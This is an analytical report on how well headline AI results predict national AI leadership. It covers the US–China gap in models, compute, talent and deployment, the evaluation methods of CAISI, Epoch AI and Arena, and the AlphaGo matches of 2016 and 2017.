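# How well headline AI demonstrations predict which country leads in AI

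## The question and the test applied to each case

Since 2016, journalists, officials and investors have repeatedly treated striking AI results, such as a program beating a champion at a board game or a model setting a record on a test, as signs of which country leads in the technology. For example, on 17 July 2026 the American news site Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead*, a day after the Beijing company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model. The article cited the model's first place in a coding test and the high rank of its text answers.

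Testers were still measuring a gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, according to the research group Epoch AI. Six days after the headline, two government testing bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed Kimi K3 "significantly below" the newest leading models at cyberattack tasks. The test was preliminary and covered only cyberattacks. The Axios article and the testers could both be right about what they measured, so it is still unclear what a public result can show about a country.

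### Terms

A *headline demonstration* is a public AI result, such as a game win, a record test score or a product launch, that the press reports widely enough to change views of which country leads. *National AI capability* is a country's combined standing in compute, talent, deployment and frontier models.

*Compute* means the chips and data centres available to train AI models (build them from data) and run them. *Talent* means the researchers and engineers who can do this work, and the students who will join them. *Deployment* is how widely a country's firms, government and public use AI, and how widely people abroad use its AI products. A *frontier model* is a general-purpose model that performs at or near the best level available at the time. General-purpose models can do many kinds of task, such as writing, coding and answering questions.

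A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule for comparing AI systems. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or accidentally, so some testers use a *held-out test*, whose questions are kept private. Epoch AI estimates that a benchmark stays useful for one to three years, after which the best models score too close to the maximum to be told apart. A *leaderboard* is a public ranking of systems by benchmark score or users' votes.

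An *open-weight model* is one that anyone can download and run because its parameters, the numbers set during training, are publicly available. Firms and governments abroad can adapt such a model on their own machines, so a country can gain users overseas through open-weight models even if its best model is no closer to the frontier than before.

### Three steps from a result to a national lead

People who conclude that a country leads in AI because one of its systems won make three inferences, often without noticing. They infer general ability from one task, a country's position from one firm's, and a later position from today's.

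Performance on a task doesn't show general ability when the task is a poor sample of what the system can do, and the developer often picks the task. In April 2026, CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its technical report, the model was about level with American models two months old. On a suite that CAISI had fixed in advance, which included tests with non-public questions, it was comparable to an American model about eight months old.

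CAISI took its method from exam marking. It gives every model *i* an ability θᵢ and every task *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ)).

It then finds the values that best fit all the passes and failures, weighting five fields equally: cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Plotting ability against release date gives the *lag*, which is how many months ago the leading country's best model performed as well as the follower's best model does now. On CAISI's scale, a model 200 points higher than another has three times the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260.

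The result depends on the choice of equal weights. On the three mathematics contests in the suite, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored slightly higher than Opus 4.6, with 97% against 92% on one of them. On PortBench, a private test in which the model must rewrite a program in another programming language, it scored 44% against Opus 4.6's 60%. The same model in the same month would therefore have made China look level in a demonstration of competition mathematics but well behind in one of software porting. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the answer, and outsiders cannot rerun its private tests. However, it reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check its set-up, and Epoch AI's separate index gives a similar average lag.

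An outdated benchmark misleads in much the same way. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) collected published scores for Indian models and the world's best models. Sarvam-105B, from the Indian company Sarvam AI, scored 98.6 on MATH-500, a mathematics test that none of the leading developers in the comparison still reported. On Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge, it scored 11.2 with tools allowed, against 64.7 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The MATH-500 score was valid, but it showed competence at something the leaders had stopped competing on.

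One firm's strong result is weaker evidence about its country than it seems, because the firm may have no equal at home. The Indian government supports twelve organisations that build models, and only one of them, Sarvam AI, publishes results across several fields. Ten have no published scores in the fields that Agarwal and Jain surveyed. Sarvam's scores might reflect a broad national effort, or Sarvam might account for most of that effort. Agarwal and Jain warn that a missing score doesn't prove missing ability, so a country with few headlines can also be stronger than it appears. CAISI judged the model and the country separately when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, in November 2025. The model lagged the leading American ones, but CAISI took its release as a sign of "growing depth" because more Chinese companies were reaching the front rank at home and among open-weight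 models worldwide. Headlines seldom report that kind of depth, though it is better evidence of a country's position than any single score.

The Chinese lag in Epoch AI's record has also varied over time, from four months to fourteen. An observer would have forecast parity within the year at the shortest lag and dismissed China as a contender at the longest. Some narrowing is lasting. UK AISI found the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks in mid-2026, down from six to ten in its earlier internal tests. But a measurement from a single date cannot separate a lasting change from the swing that comes with each new release. The commentator thezvi noted in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary and unofficial score on Epoch AI's index fell exactly on the existing Chinese trend line, so the launch may have continued the pattern that Axios thought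 it had broken.

### Which country a system belongs to

All three steps assume that a system belongs to one country, but many belong to several. A laboratory may build a system in one country while a company in another owns the laboratory and citizens of a third write much of the code. Epoch AI's table of models lists those of Google DeepMind, a London laboratory with an American owner, under both the United States and the United Kingdom. One can correctly call its results British based on staff and buildings, or American based on capital and control.

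Hardware and training data also make it harder to credit a demonstration to one country. The parts of a chip can cross borders several times before anyone installs it in a data centre. Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese laboratories of *distillation*, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, and Axios reported that Chinese companies had also obtained restricted American chips through smuggling networks. If the accusation is right, some of the capability shown in a Chinese demonstration was learned from American models. The model is just as useful to the people who run it, but distillation affects whether its developer can take the lead, because a developer has less to learn from stronger models as it catches up with them.

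Agarwal and Jain offer a three-tier scale for grading such cases, written for India but usable elsewhere. The top tier is for models that a domestic organisation trained from scratch, on chips under national control and with a significant share of domestic data. The middle tier is for models that a domestic team leads but that may rely on foreign cloud services, foreign software or a mixture of data. The lowest tier is for foreign models that a domestic team adapted. Sarvam-105B is in the top tier. Varya, a video generator, is in the lowest because the Indian company Avataar AI distilled it from a model by the Chinese company Alibaba. Agarwal and Jain admit that the boundaries are soft, because developers often do not disclose enough about training for anyone to apply the definition strictly.

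Each case below therefore names where the team worked, the owner, and any foreign chips or models the system depended on, where these are documented.

### The dimensions of a national position

At the request of four senators, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied how to compare countries in AI. Its report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), provides a method for ranking countries but does not rank them. GAO calls a nation competitive if it performs as well as or better than others on a chosen indicator. It asks analysts to decide first which outcome they care about, such as productivity, national security or influence over technical standards, so a country can be competitive for one purpose but not for another.

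GAO sorts the relevant factors under four pillars:

- science and technology, which covers research, software, hardware, data and digital infrastructure
- human capital, which covers the workforce, education and the movement of skilled people
- governance, which covers partnerships, laws, responsible practices and national leadership
- the economy, which covers the business environment, investment and business activity

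That makes fifteen factors. GAO also separates *drivers*, the conditions that bring about an outcome, from *signals*, which indicate progress towards it. In these terms, a record-setting model is one signal under one factor, software.

The factors that help a country build AI also differ somewhat from those that help it use AI. GAO asked each of 57 experts for the three most important factors. They overwhelmingly ranked research first for development, followed by data, but their answers for deployment were spread more evenly over five factors. GAO adds that countries that focus on development may miss the long-term benefits of deployment. It also says that old computer systems can slow adoption in a rich country while a poorer one with fewer of them moves quickly. A country might thus produce most of the world's famous demonstrations and still lag in the everyday use of AI.

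The four measures of national AI capability simplify this scheme. Compute corresponds to GAO's hardware and digital infrastructure, talent to its human capital pillar, and frontier models to software. Deployment draws on several of its indicators, including the number of businesses that use AI. The four measures omit governance mainly because it is hard to score, and GAO notes that the existence of a national AI strategy does not show whether the strategy works. They omit investment because much of it soon turns into chips and data centres. Without governance and investment, the measures can lag well behind a change in a country's prospects caused by a new export rule or a rush of capital. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan treated the lag in models, access to chips and the scale of spending separately for a similar reason, since each constrains Chinese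 laboratories in its own way.

The data are also uneven. GAO warns that some sources over-represent the United States, that countries define "AI talent" differently, and that indirect measures such as job postings can mislead because companies may advertise jobs they have no immediate plan to fill. Totals and shares can also support opposite conclusions, which matters for small countries such as the United Arab Emirates. Totals are the better guide for compute because a frontier model needs the same number of chips regardless of the country's population. For domestic deployment, the share of people or firms that use AI is usually more informative.

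### The test

Most of the cases concern the United States and China, and some involve Britain, South Korea or the United Arab Emirates. Each case goes through the same five stages.

1. The claim about national standing that people made in the first weeks, and who made it. A minister, a rival company and a headline writer have different reasons to exaggerate.
2. What the result showed on its own terms: the task, the opponent or the benchmark, and the conditions.
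3. The four measures at that date.
4. The same measures about two years later, or as late as the record allows.
5. A verdict.

A claim *tracked* if it agreed with the country's standing on the measures it concerned, both at the time and later. It *partly tracked* if it held on only some of those measures or at only one of those dates. It *did not track* if the measures contradicted it. The verdict depends on how the claim is worded. People can draw both "China leads in face recognition" and "China leads in AI" from the same contest, but the two claims deserve different verdicts.

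Two years is a compromise. It is long enough for several generations of models to be released and replaced, and for a country to build data centres or lose researchers. Over a much longer period, so much else happens that the original result has little bearing on the outcome. The July 2026 cases have had less than five months, so their verdicts are provisional.

A verdict of "tracked" is weaker evidence than it may seem. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index from 2023 to the end of 2025 came from the United States, so anyone who took an American launch in those years as proof of American leadership would have been right about the models, even if the launch itself showed little. The most informative demonstrations are those that pointed to a change or to a country few people expected. For these, the judgement has to depend more on the second stage of the test, which looks at what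 the result showed on its own terms.

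## Who led in compute, talent, deployment and models, 2016 to 2026

Published figures show the United States ahead of China in frontier models and compute every year since 2022. China has narrowed the gap in models, and it publishes more AI research and installs far more industrial robots than the United States. The main data series start too late to cover the earliest cases, since Epoch AI's capability index begins in January 2023 and its estimates of the world's stock of AI chips begin in 2022. Judgments of the cases from 2016 to 2021 therefore have to rely more on what each demonstration itself showed.

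The table collects the figures that cover several years. The counts of notable models are those first published for each year in the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI). The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores are for the best American and the best Chinese model at the end of each year, or on 13 August for 2026. Training compute is the estimated number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one prominent model from each country, and larger training runs may exist. The last column shows the number of AI researchers and developers who moved to the United States each year, with 2017 set at 100. A dash means that a series has no comparable figure for that year.

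| Year | Notable models, US / China | Best ECI score, US / China | Chinese lag in months | Training compute in FLOP, US / China | Moves to the US, 2017 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016–2018 | – | – | – | – | 100 (2017) |
| 2019–2021 | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2022 | 16 / 3 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 61 / 15 | 126 / 117 | more than 9 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ / – | – |
| 2024 | 40 / 15 | 143 / 133 | about 6 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ / 3.4 × 10²⁴ | about 55 |
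| 2025 | 50 / 30 | 155 / 146 | about 8 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ / 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 11 |
| August 2026 | – | 162 / 157 | about 6 | – | – |

Deployment has no column because the figures for it below are snapshots of one or two years.

### Frontier models

Epoch AI curates the list of notable models by hand, choosing those that advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. For 2022, Stanford HAI counted 16 American models, eight British and three Chinese, according to Computing's *AI investment falls for first time in a decade*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2024* counted 61 American and 15 Chinese models for 2023. Stanford HAI's next two reports counted 40 American and 15 Chinese models for 2024 (*AI Index 2025*), and 50 American and 30 Chinese for 2025 (*AI Index Report 2026*).

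Stanford HAI found that releases fell in every major region in 2025, although the published counts for China doubled from 15 in 2024 to 30 in 2025. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reported that China had doubled its output. The published counts conflict with the finding because Epoch AI keeps adding older models to its list, so the 2024 totals have grown since Stanford HAI first printed them. If Chinese releases fell to 30 in 2025, the revised Chinese count for 2024 must be above 30, at least double the original 15. The revised American count need only be above 50, compared with the original 40. The first-published figures for 2024 therefore missed proportionally more Chinese models than American ones and overstated the American lead.

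The counts also depend on how Stanford HAI assigns models to countries. It credits a country with a model if at least one author works at an institution there, so a joint project counts in full for each country involved. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) also described a finer method for research contributions, which divides the credit for each paper among its authors. Britain's count of notable models fell from eight in 2022 to one in 2025, and part of that fall may come from how models were assigned. Google released 12 notable models in 2025. Epoch AI's table lists Google DeepMind's models as both British and American, but Stanford HAI counted only one British model that year, so it can have treated at most one of them as British. South Korea came third in 2025 with five models, four of them from LG AI Research.

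A count also gives a record-breaking model the same weight as one that was only highly cited. The ECI measures quality. Epoch AI uses the same S-shaped curve as CAISI to link a model's ability to its expected score, but fits it to whole benchmarks instead of single tasks. It gives each benchmark two numbers, one for its difficulty and one for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. It gives each model the single capability number that best fits all its scores. Two models that never took the same test can therefore be compared if other models link the tests they did take. Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It estimates the error by repeating the calculation on 500 resampled versions of the data.

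To calculate the lag on a given day, Epoch AI takes the best Chinese score and finds the most recent leading American model that scored no higher, treating scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag is the time since that American model came out. On 31 December 2025, for example, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek V3.2, which scored 146.5. OpenAI's o3, released on 16 April, had scored 147.1, which counts as equal, so the lag was a little over eight months. The lag for 2023 is a lower bound. At the end of that year, the best Chinese model in the index, Yi-34B from the Beijing company 01.AI, was nine points short of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March. Chinese developers matched GPT-4 in May 2024, 14 months after its release, the longest lag in Epoch AI's record.

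The lags for August 2026 and for the ends of the earlier years come from applying this method to the scores Epoch AI published in September 2026. Epoch AI's finding about the frontier still holds in those scores. Every model that set a new record up to 13 August 2026 came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, so no Chinese model had led the index by then.

Small differences in score can change the lag by months. On 30 March 2026 the best Chinese model was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, which scored 148.2, and the lag was almost ten months. The next day Alibaba released Qwen 3.6 Plus, which scored 149.4, and the lag fell to under six months, mainly because the new score brought China within reach of a different American model. Sampling error is also larger than one point. The 90% interval for DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from 147.5 to 151.2, which is roughly three months of progress at the frontier's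 pace of about 14 points a year since late 2024. A change in the lag of a month or two is therefore weak evidence, and averages over a year or more are much more reliable.

The American lead looks somewhat different when measured in points instead of months. It was 9.1 points at the end of 2023, 9.6 a year later and 8.6 at the end of 2025. Over the same period the frontier sped up from about six points a year to 14, after OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before they answer. Chinese developers kept pace with this acceleration, an achievement that neither the lag in months nor the headlines show. By August 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, the lead had fallen to 5.2 points.

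### Compute

Few developers publish how much compute they own, but outsiders can estimate how much went into a training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. Its estimate for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released two and a half years later, is lower, at 1.5 × 10²⁵. Grok 4, which the American company xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, or about 33 times as much as Qwen3-Max. Epoch AI labels the estimates for Qwen3-Max and Grok 4 speculative, but the gap is so wide that a large error in either would not close it.

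The compute gap has probably been widening. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), using Epoch AI's data, noted that the training compute of the ten largest Chinese language models has grown about threefold a year since late 2021, compared with fivefold a year since 2018 in the rest of the world. If both rates held for three years, the ratio between the two would grow more than fourfold. In October 2024, Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* found that Chinese companies had still developed a quarter of the known models trained with at least 10²³ FLOP, a rising share, while American companies had developed over half. The first systems to reach that scale were built to play games.

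A model can outperform one that was trained with more compute. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored three points higher on the ECI than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released six months earlier, with about an eighth of the estimated training compute. Later developers can copy methods that others discovered and use algorithms that have improved since. Compute matters more for setting records, because leaders have to run their own experiments. Compute also limits how many people a country's companies can serve once a model is trained.

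Figures on chips and data centres are harder to assign to countries. Stanford HAI reports that the world's AI chips had a combined capacity equal to 17.1 million units of Nvidia's H100, a standard data-centre chip, at the end of 2025. Capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Nvidia chips supplied over 60% of it, Google and Amazon chips much of the rest, and chips from China's Huawei a small but growing share. These shares are by designer, and a chip designed by an American company may run in any country. The American lead in design also depends on factories that are mostly abroad, because the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip.

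Counts of data centres are a poor measure of AI compute because, as Stanford HAI cautions, they ignore the size of each site and how much computing it does. In 2025 the United States had 5,427 data centres, Germany 529, the United Kingdom 523 and China 449. These counts place Germany above China, but neither trained models nor chip purchases support that ranking for AI compute.

American export controls probably explain part of the difference between the two countries. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which fell outside the rule because they moved data between chips more slowly. The department tightened the rule to cover them in October 2023. In 2025 the government blocked the H20, a weaker chip designed to comply with the 2023 rule, but within months agreed to license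 it again. Chinese developers therefore had legal access to good chips for part of the period, in addition to the smuggled chips that Axios described. The controls cannot be the whole explanation, because the slower growth in Chinese training compute began in late 2021, before the first rule.

Money is another likely cause. American companies attracted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in 2025 and Chinese companies $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI figures reported by The Next Web. This ratio of 23 to one exaggerates the difference because databases of private capital don't record AI investment by Chinese state funds.

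### Talent

The United States has by far the most AI specialists among the countries in Stanford HAI's current data. The data come from the company Zeki, which identifies specialists by what they produce, such as papers, datasets and models. In 2025 the United States had 220,520 of these authors and inventors, compared with 50,460 in India, 48,520 in Germany, 34,370 in the United Kingdom, about 5,960 in South Korea and about 3,090 in the United Arab Emirates. Switzerland and Singapore lead relative to population, with about 110 per 100,000 inhabitants, against 65 in the United States, 50 in the United Kingdom and 28 in the United Arab Emirates.

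The Zeki data leave out China, so they cannot be used to compare it with the United States, the comparison that matters most for these cases. Research output allows an indirect comparison. China leads in AI publications, citations and patents granted. It produced 41 of the 100 most cited AI papers in 2024, up from 33 in 2021, which is better evidence than the totals because it counts only work that other researchers used heavily. Patents are weaker evidence. China received 74% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12%, but American patents account for 52% of the later citations to AI patents and Chinese ones for 30%. Those citation shares are also an imperfect measure, because inventors everywhere cite their own country's patents most.

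The number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States fell 89% between 2017 and 2025, and 80% in the last year. The Next Web misreported the second figure as 80% of the whole decline. For every 100 people who moved in 2017, about 55 moved in 2024 and 11 in 2025, so the last year accounts for about half of the decline.

The United States still gains more specialists than it loses, but its net inflow in 2025 was less than a tenth of the 2022 peak. With 220,000 specialists, it will not lose its lead in a year or two through weak immigration, but the fall may affect its models much later, beyond the two-year window used for the cases. Anyone who judged American talent in 2025 by the headline about arrivals would have underrated its position at that date, though they may have been right about its direction.

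### Deployment

No country leads on every measure of use. AI adoption in the United States is 28.3%, ranking it 24th in the world, according to AI Index figures reported by The Next Web. Adoption is 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates. The United States has most of the frontier models but a smaller share of users than a country with about 3,000 specialists, which fits GAO's distinction between developing AI and using it.

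Chinese companies installed 295,000 industrial robots in the latest year with figures, nearly nine times the 34,200 installed in the United States. The connection with AI is loose, since many industrial robots repeat a fixed routine and would work just as well without a learned model. The figure shows that Chinese industry is quick to automate and has machines that could use AI, but not how much AI those machines already use.

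Driverless taxis are a clearer case because the AI does the driving. In 2025 the American company Waymo reached about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities, and the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides over the year, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Apollo Go therefore averaged roughly 210,000 rides a week. Waymo's figure is a level it reached during the year rather than a yearly average, so the true gap was smaller than two to one. Both services were in mass use, and neither country had a clear lead.

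For products abroad, China's most relevant advantage is that nearly all its leading models are open-weight, while the best American ones are closed. In March 2026 the top open-weight model on Arena, a public voting site, was GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Chinese models can also be cheaper. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model of similar ability and price, and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% less to 41% more. Developers outside both countries who don't need the very best model therefore have good reason to choose a Chinese one.

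### Why two reports of spring 2026 disagreed

In April 2026 Stanford HAI announced that the performance gap between American and Chinese models had "effectively closed", with an American lead of 2.7%. Caixin Global reported this under the headline *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). On 1 May, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. The two findings conflict much less than they seem to, because the 2.7% doesn't measure how much better one model is than another.

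Stanford HAI calculated the 2.7% gap from ratings on Arena, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into ratings much like chess ratings. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI divided the 39-point difference by 1,464.

In an Elo system, only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. If *d* is the difference, the expected share of wins for the stronger side is

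E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

With d = 39 this gives 0.556, so voters should prefer the American model's answer about 56% of the time, a small but real advantage. The percentage gap, however, depends on the arbitrary starting point of the rating scale. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the expected share of wins would stay at 56% but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1,000, the gap would grow to 8.4%. The choice of divisor also changes the percentage. Stanford HAI's chapter gives the 49-point lead of the best closed model over the best open-weight one as 3.3% in one place, dividing by the higher rating, and 3.4% in another, dividing by the lower.

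The Next Web then wrote that the gap had collapsed to 2.7% from 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. The older figures are differences in the share of benchmark questions that models answered correctly, while the 2.7% is a difference in ratings, so they are not directly comparable. The gap did narrow. Stanford HAI had reported the year before that differences on two well-known benchmarks shrank from double digits in 2023 to near parity in 2024, though by then the best models scored close to the maximum on those benchmarks.

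Arena has a related weakness. Visitors ask whatever questions occur to them, and when both models answer well, votes depend on style. Stanford HAI cites a 2025 analysis by Singh and colleagues, who argued that companies able to test variants in private have an advantage, and that training on Arena-like data raises a model's standing there. CAISI gives models tasks that many of them fail, such as breaking into a computer system in a security exercise. On both scales, 200 points correspond to roughly three times the odds, but CAISI's are the odds of solving a task and Arena's are the odds of winning a vote. On Arena, Claude Opus 4.6's odds of beating the best Chinese model were 1.25 to one. On CAISI's tasks, its odds of success were three times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. The odds for GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, were about 12 times DeepSeek's.

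The 39-point Arena gap equals roughly five months of American progress, since the top American rating rose from 1,405 in February 2025 to 1,503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. This estimate is crude. Ratings on the site drift as models come and go, so it could be off by a couple of months either way. Still, five months is a plausible lag for China on the ECI, and it is far from "effectively closed". The data behind the headline about parity would also have supported one about a five-month American lead.

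The ECI helps to explain the remaining difference between five months and eight. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 149.2, within a point of GPT-5, released eight and a half months earlier. This matches CAISI's judgement that V4 Pro performed like GPT-5. However, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released four days before V4 Pro, scored higher, at 151.0, and trailed by about six and a half months. The difference between the two Chinese models is within the margin of error, and CAISI claimed only that V4 Pro was the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated. But CAISI also described the American frontier as roughly eight months ahead in general, which is towards the high end for spring 2026 on Epoch AI's scores.

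CAISI's use of private tests remains open to criticism. Two of its nine benchmarks have private questions: PortBench, which CAISI wrote, and ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles held by the ARC Prize Foundation. Outsiders cannot check whether the PortBench tasks are fair or contain errors, and DeepSeek could not check whether the set-up suited its model. Set-up can affect scores. CAISI acknowledges that its scores on a public software benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its instructions to the model and its limits on how much text the model may produce.

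CAISI's weighting of the benchmarks strengthens this criticism. V4 Pro did much worse than Opus 4.6 on three benchmarks: PortBench, ARC-AGI-2 (46% against 63%) and a cybersecurity test that CAISI assembled (32% against 46%). CAISI weights each field equally, and cybersecurity and abstract reasoning have only one benchmark each, so these three tests carry half the total weight. V4 Pro was ahead on four of the other six benchmarks and at most five points behind on the remaining two. Its cybersecurity score was also an estimate from a subset of the tasks. Someone who distrusted those three tests could reasonably conclude that the models were level.

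The argument for private tests is that public ones have failed in ways that make developers' models look better than they are. Models may have trained on the questions, and the questions may be faulty. Stanford HAI reports that reviewers found up to 42% of the questions in a widely used mathematics benchmark were invalid. In 2025 Meta was accused of using special variants of Llama 4 to improve its leaderboard ranking, which it disputed. CAISI chose its tests before it saw any results and gave every model the same limits, so it could not pick the tests that made DeepSeek look weak.

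On balance, the eight-month lag estimated for V4 Pro looks sound. Epoch AI has no government role and weights its benchmarks differently, yet it also places the model beside GPT-5. The two groups use related statistical methods and probably some of the same public benchmarks, so their agreement is not fully independent, but it makes it unlikely that CAISI's private tests created the lag. Outsiders could check the estimate further if PortBench were published once newer tests have replaced it.

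## AlphaGo, 2016 and 2017

DeepMind, a London laboratory owned by Google, developed AlphaGo, a computer program that plays the board game Go. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol of South Korea, the world's strongest player of the previous decade, by four games to one. In May 2017, in Wuzhen, China, a newer version beat Ke Jie, a 19-year-old Chinese player who topped the world rankings, by three games to none. Ke lost the first game by half a point, the smallest possible margin, and resigned the other two.

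Many people took the matches as a sign that China was behind the United States, or the West, in AI. Checking that claim requires considering what a Go match can show, then looking at a few indicators from 2015 to 2018, because the yearly data start later.

### How AlphaGo worked

Go players take turns placing stones on the 361 points of a 19-by-19 grid, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. A stone can go on almost any empty point, so there are about 17 billion ways to play the first four moves. No computer can check every line of play to the end of the game. Before AlphaGo, experts thought a program was at least ten years away from beating an elite professional.

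*AlphaGo* (Silver and Hassabis, 2016) explains how DeepMind made the problem manageable with two neural networks, which are systems that learn patterns from examples. The *policy network* predicted promising next moves so that the program could ignore the rest. If it kept only five candidates at each turn, for example, looking four moves ahead would mean checking 625 sequences instead of 17 billion. The *value network* estimated which side would win from a given position, so the program didn't have to follow each sequence to the end of the game.

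AlphaGo combined its policy network and value network using a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. Before each move, it simulated many continuations of the game. The policy network suggested the moves in each simulation, and the value network evaluated the resulting position. Early versions also played fast, random moves to the end of the game to get another estimate of who would win. AlphaGo then chose the move that had done best across the simulations.

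DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million moves from games between human experts, until it could predict the human's move 57% of the time, compared with the previous record of 44%. Imitation alone would not produce a player better than the people it copied, so DeepMind then used reinforcement learning, making versions of the network play thousands of games against each other and adjusting them towards the moves that led to wins. DeepMind also used games of self-play to train the value network.

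Later versions needed less human help. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, told a forum in Wuzhen that the version playing Ke had trained entirely on games that earlier versions had played against themselves, according to Andy Okun, who reported from the event. In October 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves and used no human games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017) reports that after three days of training the program won 100 games to none against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

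AlphaGo used less hardware as it improved. It ran on 176 graphics processors (GPUs) when it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, in 2015. It used 48 of Google's own chips for neural networks, called TPUs, against Lee Sedol in Seoul, and only four against Ke in Wuzhen. Business Insider's *Here's how much computing power Google DeepMind needed to beat Lee Sedol* gave 176 GPUs and 1,202 ordinary processors for the Seoul match, but those figures came from a paper DeepMind had published two months earlier about the older version. Google says that TPUs powered AlphaGo in Seoul. DeepMind's charts put the Wuzhen version over 1,000 Elo points above the Seoul version, which implies, by the Elo formula, that it should win more than 99% of games between them.

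AlphaGo could play on four chips, but training it took far more. Silver and Hassabis wrote in 2016 that DeepMind had made extensive use of Google's cloud computing service.

### What people concluded at the time

Kai-Fu Lee, a former Apple and Microsoft manager who runs a venture capital fund in Beijing, described two readings of the matches in his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). Some American observers saw a triumph for Western technology companies, which had dominated the internet and now seemed ready to dominate AI. People in Beijing's technology district saw a challenge, and Lee called the defeats China's "Sputnik Moment". His fund stood to gain from a Chinese AI boom, so he had a reason to favour this story, but others had told it before him. In July 2017 Quartz, citing The New York Times, reported that two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI said the Go defeats had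 played a role in its new AI plan. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) had already used the Sputnik comparison.

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The launch was good evidence that Soviet rockets could reach orbit, and the Soviet Union put the first person in space in 1961, but it did not predict who would reach the Moon. The alarmed Americans founded NASA, subsidised science education and landed there 12 years after Sputnik. People who compare a defeat to Sputnik are therefore claiming that the winner is ahead now and predicting that the shock will make the loser catch up. Kai-Fu Lee believed both, and expected China to succeed.

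Writers disagreed about which match shocked China. Star Tribune's *Business bookshelf* (2018) dated the shock to 27 May 2017, when Ke lost his last game. Jeffrey Ding, then a researcher at Oxford University, chose the Seoul match a year earlier, calling it "a watershed moment" in Boston Global Forum's *How China tried and failed to win the AI race* and pointing to Chinese search data. The size of the audiences supports Ding. More than 280 million people in China watched the Seoul games, by Kai-Fu Lee's account, while most Americans barely noticed them. Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of Ke's defeat, even though the Chinese Go Association had helped to organise the event.

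### A London laboratory with an American owner

DeepMind's laboratory was in London, but Google had bought the company in 2014 for about £400 million, so the owner, chips and cloud service were American. Axios called the program "Google's AlphaGo". Kai-Fu Lee noted that DeepMind was British but credited the win to the West.

AlphaGo would miss the top tier of Agarwal and Jain's scale for either country, because the research organisation that built it was in Britain but the United States controlled the chips. It is fairest to treat AlphaGo as evidence of British strength in talent and American strength in compute. Britain's later fall in notable models, as training costs rose enormously, fits this division.

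The nationality of the losing players had even less to do with national AI capability. DeepMind wanted the strongest opponents, and Lee Sedol and Ke Jie happened to be East Asian. No South Korean or Chinese program took part in either match, so the results could not show how the countries compared in AI. The matches felt like national defeats because of Go's place in Chinese and Korean culture.

### Who was ahead, and how anyone could tell

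Before the Seoul match, DeepMind published a comparison of AlphaGo with the strongest other Go programs. Running on a single machine, AlphaGo won 499 of 500 games against them. It also beat them after giving them four free moves at the start. This was much better evidence of DeepMind's lead over other developers than a win against any human, though it got far less attention. The comparison covered only Go, and only at one date.

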